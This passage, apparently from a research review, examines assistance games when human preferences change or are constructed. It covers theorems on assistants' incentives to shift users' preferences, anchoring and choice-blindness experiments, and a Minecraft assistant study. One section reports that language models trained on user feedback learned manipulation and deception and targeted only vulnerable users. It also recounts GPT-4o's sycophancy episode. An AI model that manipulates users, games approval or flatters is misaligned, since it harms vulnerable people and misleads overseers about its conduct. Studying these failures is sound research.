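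An engineer can still limit how far a system moves users' preferences from a chosen baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports simulations in which a penalty kept the preference shifts that recommenders induced much closer to those the designers had defined as safe. The method needs a model of how users choose, and there is no ground truth about their preferences to check it against. It also doesn't settle which shifts should count as safe.

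### Long and short horizons

Optimizing real-time reward is safe for Bob if the assistant plans only two steps ahead, which suggests that designers should keep planning horizons short. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues seems to support this. They say that a policy influences a person if it changes how her θ is likely to develop compared with inaction, and that an objective gives an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

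The theorem covers finite problems without randomness in which the person has two possible reward functions. The assistant has an action that irreversibly changes her original θ to the new one. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher average reward per step under her new θ than any policy could earn under her original θ without the change. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her θ.

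The proof compares a one-time loss with a permanent gain. If changing her loses C in total and then gains g more per step, the net gain over n steps is roughly gn − C, which is positive once n exceeds C/g. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he reverts when the assistant stops. But the same arithmetic applies to him. With g = 90 and C = 200, conversion yields a net gain once n exceeds about 2.2.

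This doesn't show that the influence is bad, since an assistant that taught someone to love chess could meet the same condition. It also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, or whether a real system would discover the change that increases reward. The result is a warning about real-time reward in particular, because even a small permanent difference in how generously two versions of a person score their lives will eventually outweigh any fixed loss of reward from moving from one to the other.

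Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps to carry out or to produce reward, but it can also leave later harms out of the plan. A recommender that plans one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the reader being less satisfied later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a change that removes one kind of influence can introduce another, and a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to make people addicted.

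The relation between horizon and influence can be irregular. In one construction by Carroll and colleagues, influence maximizes real-time reward only for horizons between 6 and 15 steps. In another, it does so for every odd horizon and no even one. Carroll and colleagues consider such endless switching unlikely in practice, but the example shows that neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer.

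It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Some recommenders choose one item at a time, but base each choice on predicted viewing time for the whole session. When engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect data and retrain it, each round improves the policy by the long-term measure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose.

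### How far the conclusion reaches

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suspect that there is no definitive notion of optimal behavior when preferences change, but they remain hopeful about acceptable behavior, because people help one another without a theory of what is optimal.

Their examples show that none of the eight is a safe general rule, since one counterexample to each is enough, but not how often the failures would occur. The labels "undesirable" and "too cautious" are the authors' own moral judgments, as they acknowledge. They also say there is nothing wrong with privileged reward if θ* leads to good behavior, but choosing θ* is an ethical decision that the reward functions don't determine.

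The comparison of Bob and Diana is better evidence for the general conclusion than the eight separate failures, because it covers every objective that uses only the rewards and transitions, including ones nobody has proposed yet. A critic can respond that the rewards and transitions leave out what matters, such as whether the influence works by deception. Bob's case may be more about false beliefs than values, because Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs. An objective based on what he would want if he knew the facts might protect him. It would help less with Derek, who could know that poetry will make him unhappy and still want to be a poet.

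The model also omits what people think about being changed. Carroll and colleagues admit that their reward functions cannot directly evaluate a transition from one θ to another. If they could, Bob might object to conversion and Diana might welcome being energized, which would distinguish the two cases. But these attitudes can change too, and exposed Bob may be grateful for what the assistant showed him.

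Kanwal and Tran build their alternative on such attitudes, which they call meta-preferences. They keep beliefs separate from preferences, and their assistant maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the total conflict over time between her immediate wants, goals and deeper values. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. This second limit would not protect Bob, who has no complaints once he has been converted. Stopping the assistant would require separate limits on manipulation and false belief, and designers would still have to decide how strict to make them. Kanwal and Tran present the formalism as a sketch.

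They also fairly criticize ParetoUD for being so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, but they go too far in claiming that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction is always at least as good as itself, but another policy may be better by every θ. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore recommends encouraging either career and rules out inaction. It is useful when a person's possible selves disagree about which action is best but agree that some action is better than inaction.

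### Change that the assistant cannot cause

If preferences change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the assistant cannot gain by changing them. The online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues models this situation. It lasts T rounds, each with its own θ, which nature fixes before play and only the human sees. The assistant responds to the human's action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant also sees.

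This game uses real-time reward because each round's reward depends on that round's θ. The assistant can't exploit this by influencing the human, but the reward still favors her present preferences over her earlier ones. If she resolved yesterday to eat well and wants fast food today, today's θ determines the reward.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules, chosen by someone who knows the whole sequence in advance. One rule gives the human an action for each θ, and the other gives the assistant a response to each human action. For a number α between 0 and 1, the α-regret is α times the benchmark's total reward, minus the players' total reward.

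Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, with α equal to 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), expected regret can grow as slowly as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors for the number of actions. If the players agree beforehand on a code that the human can use to announce changes of plan, the rate improves to √T. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. As the number of rounds grows, the regret per round shrinks to zero, leaving the players with the guaranteed 63% of the benchmark.

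The 63% figure comes from the difficulty of choosing a good set of responses. Suppose a device has three buttons and its user has ten possible wishes. Each response the assistant could attach to a button satisfies some of the wishes, and choosing the three that together satisfy the most is an example of the maximum coverage problem. A simple method adds one response at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most additional wishes. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total, so the final gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total. This bound rises toward 1/e, about 37%, as k grows, so the method always reaches at least 63% of the best total.

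Finding a better approximation is NP-hard in general, and the limit on efficient algorithms for assistance games follows from this. Because the players must learn during play, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method than adding responses one by one, but it also relies on diminishing returns.

The human's role is demanding. She computes a plan for both players from all the θs so far, then follows her half of it. Her preferences may change every round, but she must rarely change the plan by which she expresses them, so that the assistant has time to learn from the rewards which response suits each of her actions.

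### When preferences respond to the players

The guarantee depends on nature fixing the sequence in advance. For the adaptive case, where nature chooses each θ after seeing the earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games regret must grow in proportion to T, whatever learning algorithms the players use.

In their construction, the human has N possible preferences but only N − 1 signals, with N at least 3. The players earn 1 if the assistant identifies her preference and 0 otherwise. With three preferences and two signals, in every round there is at least one preference that the assistant will identify with probability at most one half, because the players choose their rules independently given the history. Nature sees the history and picks that preference, so the players average at most 0.5 per round.

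A fixed code chosen in hindsight would have done better. The rarest of the three preferences came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a code that gave each of the other two its own signal would have been right in at least two thirds of them. The players therefore lose at least 1/6 per round relative to that code, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds. With N preferences, the loss is at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round.

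This bound measures regret against the full benchmark, whereas the earlier guarantee is for only 63% of it. The two are compatible with three or four preferences, because 63% of two thirds or of three quarters is less than one half. With five preferences and four signals, the benchmark is at least 0.8, and 63.2% of that is about 0.506, which is more than one half. The same argument then rules out the 63% guarantee too, as it does for any larger number of preferences.

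The failure in this proof comes from an opponent that always selects the preference the players are most likely to miscommunicate. It does not come from a lack of self-knowledge, because the human sees every θ. People's preferences may change in response to an assistant, but rarely in whatever way would defeat it. The theorem shows that no general guarantee is possible without some assumption about how preferences respond.

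*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) studies a recommender that repeatedly offers an agent a small menu. The agent's choices gradually change its preferences in a way the recommender doesn't know in advance. If past choices affect preferences within certain limits, the recommender's average regret can still shrink to zero against a wide range of targets. But this regret is calculated from a measure of loss that is separate from the agent's preferences. The result is therefore about steering someone whose tastes change, and it doesn't establish that the person would want to go where the recommender leads.

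Regret also becomes misleading when the players' actions affect θ. Suppose the assistant shows Bob conspiracy theories in all n rounds. His θ is the original one in the first round and the altered one afterward. The best fixed rule for that sequence would have done nothing in the first round and shown him the theories in all the others. The assistant's regret is therefore only 110, however long the game lasts. An assistant that never showed him anything would have left his θ unchanged and had zero regret. By this measure, both assistants do almost perfectly in the long run, even though the first turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

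Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is inadequate when the opponent adapts to the learner's actions, because a different policy would have produced a different sequence of rewards. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this setting. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by following another policy from the start. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks to zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suitable algorithms can guarantee this if the opponent's memory is limited.

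Bob has the shortest possible memory, since his θ depends only on the assistant's last action. Always showing him conspiracy theories earns a real-time reward of 100n − 200, while leaving him alone earns 10n. Leaving him alone therefore has a policy regret of about 90 per round, and an algorithm that reduced its policy regret would learn to convert him.

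## Experiments on whether people have settled preferences

In all the models so far, the human has a θ at any given moment, though in some she doesn't know it and in some it changes. But many psychologists have concluded that real people often construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in which something that should not affect a settled preference changes people's answers.

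### Picking one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet she picked.

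Most students set prices that contradicted their choices. Of 173 male students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal, pricing the safe bet higher after picking the long shot, was one that 83% of the students never made. These bets were imaginary. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and made each decision three times. Six of them always reversed when they had picked the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Reversals were less common in a group that named buying prices instead of selling prices, but 46 of the 66 people in that group still made the expected reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

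Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these could be random slips. Suppose everyone has one true ranking of each pair. Let p be the share of cases in which the safe bet truly ranks higher, r the error rate in choosing and s the error rate in pricing. The probability of picking the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher is then

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

Similar formulas cover the other combinations, and together they can be solved for p(1 − p). No real p makes that product larger than 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. At p = 0.5, which brings the product closest to those results, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

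This test is less decisive than it looks, because random error would have produced fairly similar figures if the choices in the first experiment had been coin tosses and only the prices had reflected a preference. But 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight", and their preferences were as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent. Repeated answers are even better evidence against random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who picked the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

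The reversals also followed a pattern. Across 49 pairs of bets, people were more likely to price the long shot higher when its prize was much larger than the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they picked. Possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who price a bet start from the prize and reduce it too little, whereas people who choose can compare the two bets feature by feature. An observer who knows whether a person is pricing or choosing can therefore partly predict the reversal.

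### Prices from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number, or anchor, can strongly affect how much people will pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate it. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than a cordless trackball.

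A lack of information about the products might explain this, so Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise. In one experiment, 132 people heard it for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear more sounds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and the groups' answers did not converge over nine rounds. All groups asked for more money to hear longer sounds, so each person's answers looked as though they came from a stable preference.

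Ariely and colleagues explain this by "imprinting". They propose that a person starts with only a range of acceptable prices. Something irrelevant may determine her first answer within that range, and she then keeps her later answers consistent with it. To test this, they gave 44 students three different sounds with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same anchors. The students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just seen the 90-cent anchor, while those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63. The first anchor therefore had a stronger effect than the latest one, even though it came with a different sound.

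Later attempts to reproduce the anchoring effects have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for consumer goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. They caution that theirs was a single small experiment and that the loss of the original data makes an exact comparison difficult. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, did find an effect. In their first experiment, each additional dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents. They varied how they recruited people and how they generated the anchors, but neither explained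 why earlier results had disagreed.

| Study | What people valued | After a low anchor | After a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Keyboard | $31 | $28 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Keyboard | $37 | $48 |
| Ariely and colleagues | Noise | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Maniadis and colleagues | Noise | 20 cents | 25 cents |

The keyboard rows show how much people would pay when their anchors were in the bottom and top fifths. The noise rows show the payments people wanted after anchors of 10 and 50 cents.

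*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many kinds of judgments, finds a large effect overall. It also finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have a financial incentive to answer carefully, and the keyboard experiment had both features. Prices probably do have an arbitrary component, but for ordinary goods it is likely much smaller than the 2003 figures suggest. The evidence for imprinting is weaker because it comes from a small experiment in the same series.

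The experiments also leave unclear how much of a preference is arbitrary. In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 90 students priced the noise after seeing an anchor, then ranked it among other annoyances. On average, they ranked it just below missing a bus by a few seconds and just above discovering they had bought spoiled milk. The anchor changed their prices but not the noise's rank, so people may know how much they dislike a noise compared with other nuisances without knowing how to put a price on it. But even these comparisons may not always be settled. Maniadis and colleagues note that anchors also affected answers in an experiment where people traded one unpleasant experience for another. Ariely and colleagues report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

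### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they receive the option they rejected. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The researcher then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

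Participants often failed to notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. Petter Johansson, the lead researcher, told the British Psychological Society's BPS Digest that interviews afterward had ruled out that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such switches when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

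These results are weaker evidence about preferences than about memory and self-explanation. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the paired faces equally attractive, so any preference between them was probably slight. A participant could have had a real preference, acted on it and forgotten it a few seconds later.

The results still matter for an assistant that checks its inferences by talking to the user. A traveler who asked for trip B and fluently explains why might have explained a choice of trip A just as fluently. If the assistant books the wrong trip, it can't treat her silence as confirmation, because she may not notice the error.

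### Discovered preferences and stable tastes

Economists have been slower than psychologists to give up the idea that people have settled preferences. Charles Plott, who reproduced preference reversals with David Grether in 1979, later offered another explanation for them in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. His discovered preference hypothesis is that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. If he is right, beginners will give erratic or biased answers that become stable with experience. In an assistance game, this would mean that the human is still learning a fixed θ.

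Some market experiments support this. In a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether, people who repeatedly bid for bets in an auction adjusted their bids to the market price, and preference reversals became less common. Ariely and colleagues mention another experiment in which trading in a market roughly halved the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty ignoring what they know when predicting the judgments of those who know less.

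But people's answers can settle without anyone having discovered a preference. Ariely and colleagues auctioned the unpleasant noise to 53 students in groups of six to eight, after giving each group an anchor of 10 cents or $1. The three lowest bidders in each round had to listen, and each received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Bids within each group converged over nine rounds, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move toward a common price. The average payment was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. An experimenter who watched only one group might conclude that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

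A good test of discovery should therefore start people from different anchors and check whether their bids converge with experience. The bids did not converge in this auction, although a defender of Plott could reasonably reply that nine rounds with an artificial noise are very little experience. But that reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone says in advance how much experience is enough.

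Market experiments are also limited because economists often set the participants' preferences themselves, for example by paying a known amount for each unit a participant acquires. These experiments can show that people pursue a given goal sensibly, but not that they had settled goals of their own. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott acknowledges that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. The theory's usefulness to economists is not evidence that a particular traveler has a θ.

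Everyday life offers stronger evidence of settled preferences. Psychologists who follow the same people over many years find that occupational interests and broad values, such as the importance someone attaches to tradition or achievement, are fairly stable in adulthood. Even a preference that began by chance can last. A woman who took up the clarinet because it was the only instrument left in the school cupboard may still love it forty years later. Her preference would be stable enough for an assistance game, which requires θ to stay fixed only while the game lasts. The experiments raise more doubt about preferences involving new options, unfamiliar trade-offs and prices than about long-standing tastes.

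### Three explanations for the same choices

Choices alone may not show what kind of preference lies behind them. Suppose an assistant helps a traveler plan ten weekends. For each one it finds a quiet place and a lively place, both new to her, and asks for her view. Its log shows that she favored the quiet place six times and the lively one four times. At least three explanations fit:

- **Noise.** Her θ favors quiet places, and each answer matches it with probability 0.6.
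- **Context.** She favors the quiet place when the assistant asks her to choose, and the lively one when it asks what she would pay for each. It asks her to choose with probability 0.6, and the log doesn't record which question it used.
- **Construction.** She has no preference between two places until the assistant asks. The form of the question then determines her answer in the same way as under context, but she sticks to that answer whenever the same weekend comes up again.

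All three give the logged sequence the same probability, 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. Their probabilities also match for any other sequence, so a longer log of this kind would not help distinguish them.

Recording the form of the question would help. Suppose she favored the quiet place all six times the assistant asked her to choose, and the lively one all four times it asked for prices. Context and construction predict this pattern with certainty, while noise gives it a probability of 0.0012, so the evidence favors either of them over noise by about 840 to 1. To tell context from construction, the assistant has to ask about the same weekend again in the other form. The explanations predict how often she will favor the quiet place:

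| Explanation | First asked to choose | First asked for prices | Asked to choose after giving prices for the same weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Context | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Construction | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Even this test can mislead, because someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it just to seem consistent.

The main experiments resemble parts of this test. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded the form of each question, so they could reject noise as the only explanation. Their participants priced the bets after choosing between them, and the prices often contradicted the choices. That favors context over the idea that a first answer fixes all later ones. In the experiment with rising and falling anchors, however, the first anchor still affected people's prices after the context had changed, which favors construction. The results are compatible if a first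 answer affects only later answers of a similar kind, as Ariely and colleagues propose. A first price would then influence later prices without determining later choices.

### What the assistant can infer

If the traveler's answers are only noisy, the assistant can average out the noise by asking more times. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 85% of the time with 25 answers and about 98% with 101.

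If context affects her answers, asking more often can make the assistant confidently wrong. Suppose it always asks her to price the two places, and she prices the lively one higher ten times in a row. An assistant that started with even odds and assumed each answer was 60% accurate would now put the odds at 58 to 1 that she prefers lively places. If it had always asked her to choose instead, and she had picked the quiet place each time, it would be equally sure that she prefers quiet ones. To avoid this, it needs a model of how the form of a question affects her answers. For example, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that large prizes inflate the prices people put on bets.

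Even with a model of context, the assistant still doesn't know which answer to act on. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had reversed with real money at stake, and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer explained how someone could use their inconsistency to keep taking points from them. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. The students who changed may have recognized a mistake, or they may have given in, since the interviewers pressed harder when a student resisted.

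Construction is a more serious problem for the assistance game, because the traveler had no θ to infer before the assistant asked. Her answer may create a lasting preference, and the assistant could play the game normally from then on, but its question would already have helped determine θ. Suppose a weekend in a lively place would be worth 10 to her once she prefers lively places, and a weekend in a quiet place would be worth 8 once she prefers quiet ones. An assistant that maximizes the reward she will later experience would ask for prices so that she comes to prefer lively places. Carroll and colleagues describe this incentive to influence people, and here the assistant can act on it by asking a single ordinary question.

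How often this problem arises depends on how wide the range of unsettled answers is. Ariely and colleagues give the example of someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. An anchor could determine whether she buys it at $25, but she would refuse it at $60 whatever the anchor. Yoon and colleagues found that anchoring effects depend on how the anchors compare with the prices people typically offer, which fits this account.

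An assistant could therefore ask about an important decision in more than one way. If the answers agree, they are better evidence of a θ that existed before the questions. If they differ, the assistant should treat the matter as unsettled instead of averaging the answers into a preference she may not have. In the keyboard experiment, such an assistant would soon have learned which product a student preferred, but would have had much less reason to be confident about how much to spend.

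## Studies of working assistants and their users

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant for a Minecraft game with about 10^400 possible goals and tested it with real people. Most working assistants are trained in other ways, so studies of them are only indirect evidence about assistance games. But some of those studies involve people who are still deciding what they want, unlike the Minecraft players.

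### Building houses in Minecraft

The game takes place in a Minecraft world of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is a complete house plan that only the human can see. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either correctly places or removes a block, and −1 when either does so incorrectly.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Placing a block increases the expected immediate reward only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong, and early in training the assistant's guesses were usually wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this change abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain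 by stopping the human from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, and works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the history of play and estimates, for each position, how likely each type of block is to belong there. This is an approximate posterior over θ.
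2. The same network predicts what the human will do next.
3. A tree search uses both predictions to simulate the results of different actions, and the assistant acts on what the search finds.
4. After each batch of play, training adjusts the network to fit the actual houses, the human's actual moves and the results of the search.

With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7% and reduced the number to 191. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

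The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player, two of which learned only to maximize reward. Those two predicted real players badly and worked much too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Assistants trained with them also did worst, which the researchers attribute to modeling people as rational or noisily rational. Many of the proofs about obedience make the same assumption.

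The chosen human model combined planning with imitation of real players, so a practical assistance game does not need to assume that the human is noisily rational. But the model imitated recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses from a visible plan, so it learned how people act when they know what they are building.

The researchers then compared the game with two other ways to train an assistant. One assistant learned to predict human actions without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident, much as code autocomplete does. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human helper.

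| How the assistant was trained | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| Predicting human actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Predicting, then imitating an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings and the method that the assistance game is meant to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The results therefore favor the game over prediction and imitation, but do not show whether it outperforms RLHF.

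### What the players already knew

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each received one house, chosen at random from a set the assistant had never seen, and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. They were not told which helper they had. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

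The participants had a fixed goal and could display it as a translucent blueprint over the building site. By the fourth assisted or unassisted round, they had already built the same house four times. They might still misplace a block, so the study allows for mistakes in carrying out a plan, but it does not test people who were unsure what they wanted, changed their minds or decided as they built.

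The houses came from an earlier project, in which people could build any house they liked. Some of those builders may well have decided on the roof only after seeing the walls, but the dataset records the finished structures. The assistance game then used each finished house as a θ that existed from the first move. An assistant that had joined one of the original builders halfway through might have had no complete plan to infer.

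Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it would break the others at that height. This is useful when the player is correcting a mistake. But someone who is still designing her house might break a block to see how a lower wall would look. The assistant's human model was trained on people with a plan, so the assistant cannot represent that motive and could easily demolish the rest of the wall before she has decided.

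A search found no user study of an assistance game in which participants did not know their own goal. The closest experiment, the slot-machine study by Pandya and colleagues, did not involve the players' own tastes.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for training chatbots. A language model would play a user with a written task, the assistant would talk to this simulated user over many turns, and another model would judge whether the task was done. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, which ordinary RLHF discourages by rewarding a highly rated next response. Fooling the user would not help the assistant, because the judge would score the result against the task description.

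In this design, the simulated user has a goal before the conversation begins. A person who opens a chat to work out whether to change jobs has no task description for a judge to consult. The proposed version for programmers relaxes the assumption a little. There θ is a set of tests that the code must pass, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs she hasn't noticed. She would know only part of θ, but it would still not change during the conversation.

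### Assistants trained on approval

A developer can also train an assistant directly on whether users approve of its responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modeled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

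A small calculation shows why an assistant might learn to manipulate only vulnerable users, and why a developer might miss it. Suppose users approve of honest answers 70% of the time, while vulnerable users approve of manipulative answers 95% of the time and everyone else approves of them 20% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone yields an approval rate of 21.5%. Manipulating only the vulnerable yields 70.5%, compared with 70% for honesty. The overall rate hardly changes, but training still rewards the assistant each time it manipulates a vulnerable user.

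These models maximized approval itself, so they were not playing assistance games. An assistant in an assistance game treats approval as evidence about θ and gains nothing from approval that θ doesn't support. That protects users only if the assistant can't influence θ, which the models of changing preferences don't guarantee. The simulation measured only whether simulated users approved, so it can't show how many real people are vulnerable or whether manipulation would change what they want.

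A milder form of the problem appeared in a working product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, a few days after its release because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company attributed this to several interacting changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode cannot isolate the effect of that signal because several changes were made at once, but it does show that people's ratings in the moment can push a model toward behavior that many of them reject once they recognize it.

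Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and report that language models affirm users far more than other people do. In experiments, sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts.

The first of these effects is a changed belief. The second may or may not be a changed preference. Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister and wants to stay close to her. An assistant assures her that the quarrel was entirely her sister's fault, so she doesn't apologize. If she still wants to be close, her θ has not changed, and the assistant has caused a preference error. If she has come to care less about her sister, her preference has changed.

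An experimenter could test whether the assistant had changed her beliefs or her preferences by later giving her an accurate account of the quarrel and asking again whether she would apologize. If she became willing again, the assistant had probably changed only her beliefs. If she still refused, a changed preference would be more likely, although pride or a wish to seem consistent could also explain her refusal. The difference matters to the assistance game because θ remains an undisputed standard only if her preferences stayed the same, and by that standard the assistant did badly.

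### People who were still choosing a career

The study by Nepal and colleagues also covers people who were still forming a goal. It analyzes a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. The agent was an ordinary chatbot with written instructions, not a player in an assistance game. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277, of whom 224 finished.

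In the larger sample, people who had talked to the agent were afterward less committed to their plans and more doubtful about their careers than those who had written alone. They also reported a weaker sense of purpose. These effects were small, with standardized coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08. But the agent group also scored higher on career flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

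It is unclear whether this was bad for them. The program was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one, so by that standard the agent did slightly worse than a form that costs almost nothing to run. But a person who discovers that she knew less about nursing than she thought has good reason to feel less committed to it. The questionnaires measured how settled people were, and people could have become less settled because they learned something, because what they wanted changed, or because they were questioned.

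Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 messages from the two samples, using language models that they had first checked against human coders. They recorded how often the agent praised, advised or challenged people, and how often it demanded a decision. People who received more demands for a decision were more doubtful at the end, while praise was not linked to any outcome.

The survey included one question for each decision, but the agent tended to ask again when someone hesitated. In one exchange, it asked whether a participant would do better to seek advice or to apply widely for jobs. The participant wanted to combine the two. The agent then asked which felt like the right next step, and the participant guessed seeking advice, perhaps the following week.

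In an assistance game, the assistant would have reason to treat that last answer as evidence about θ. If it modeled the participant as noisily rational, it would raise the probability that seeking advice was the better option, even though the participant had declined to rank the two options in the previous answer. Across the trial, conversations generally ended with firmer plans than they began with, yet the agent group had more doubts when the program was over. An assistant that looked only at the conversations could therefore have concluded that people were becoming surer of their preferences.

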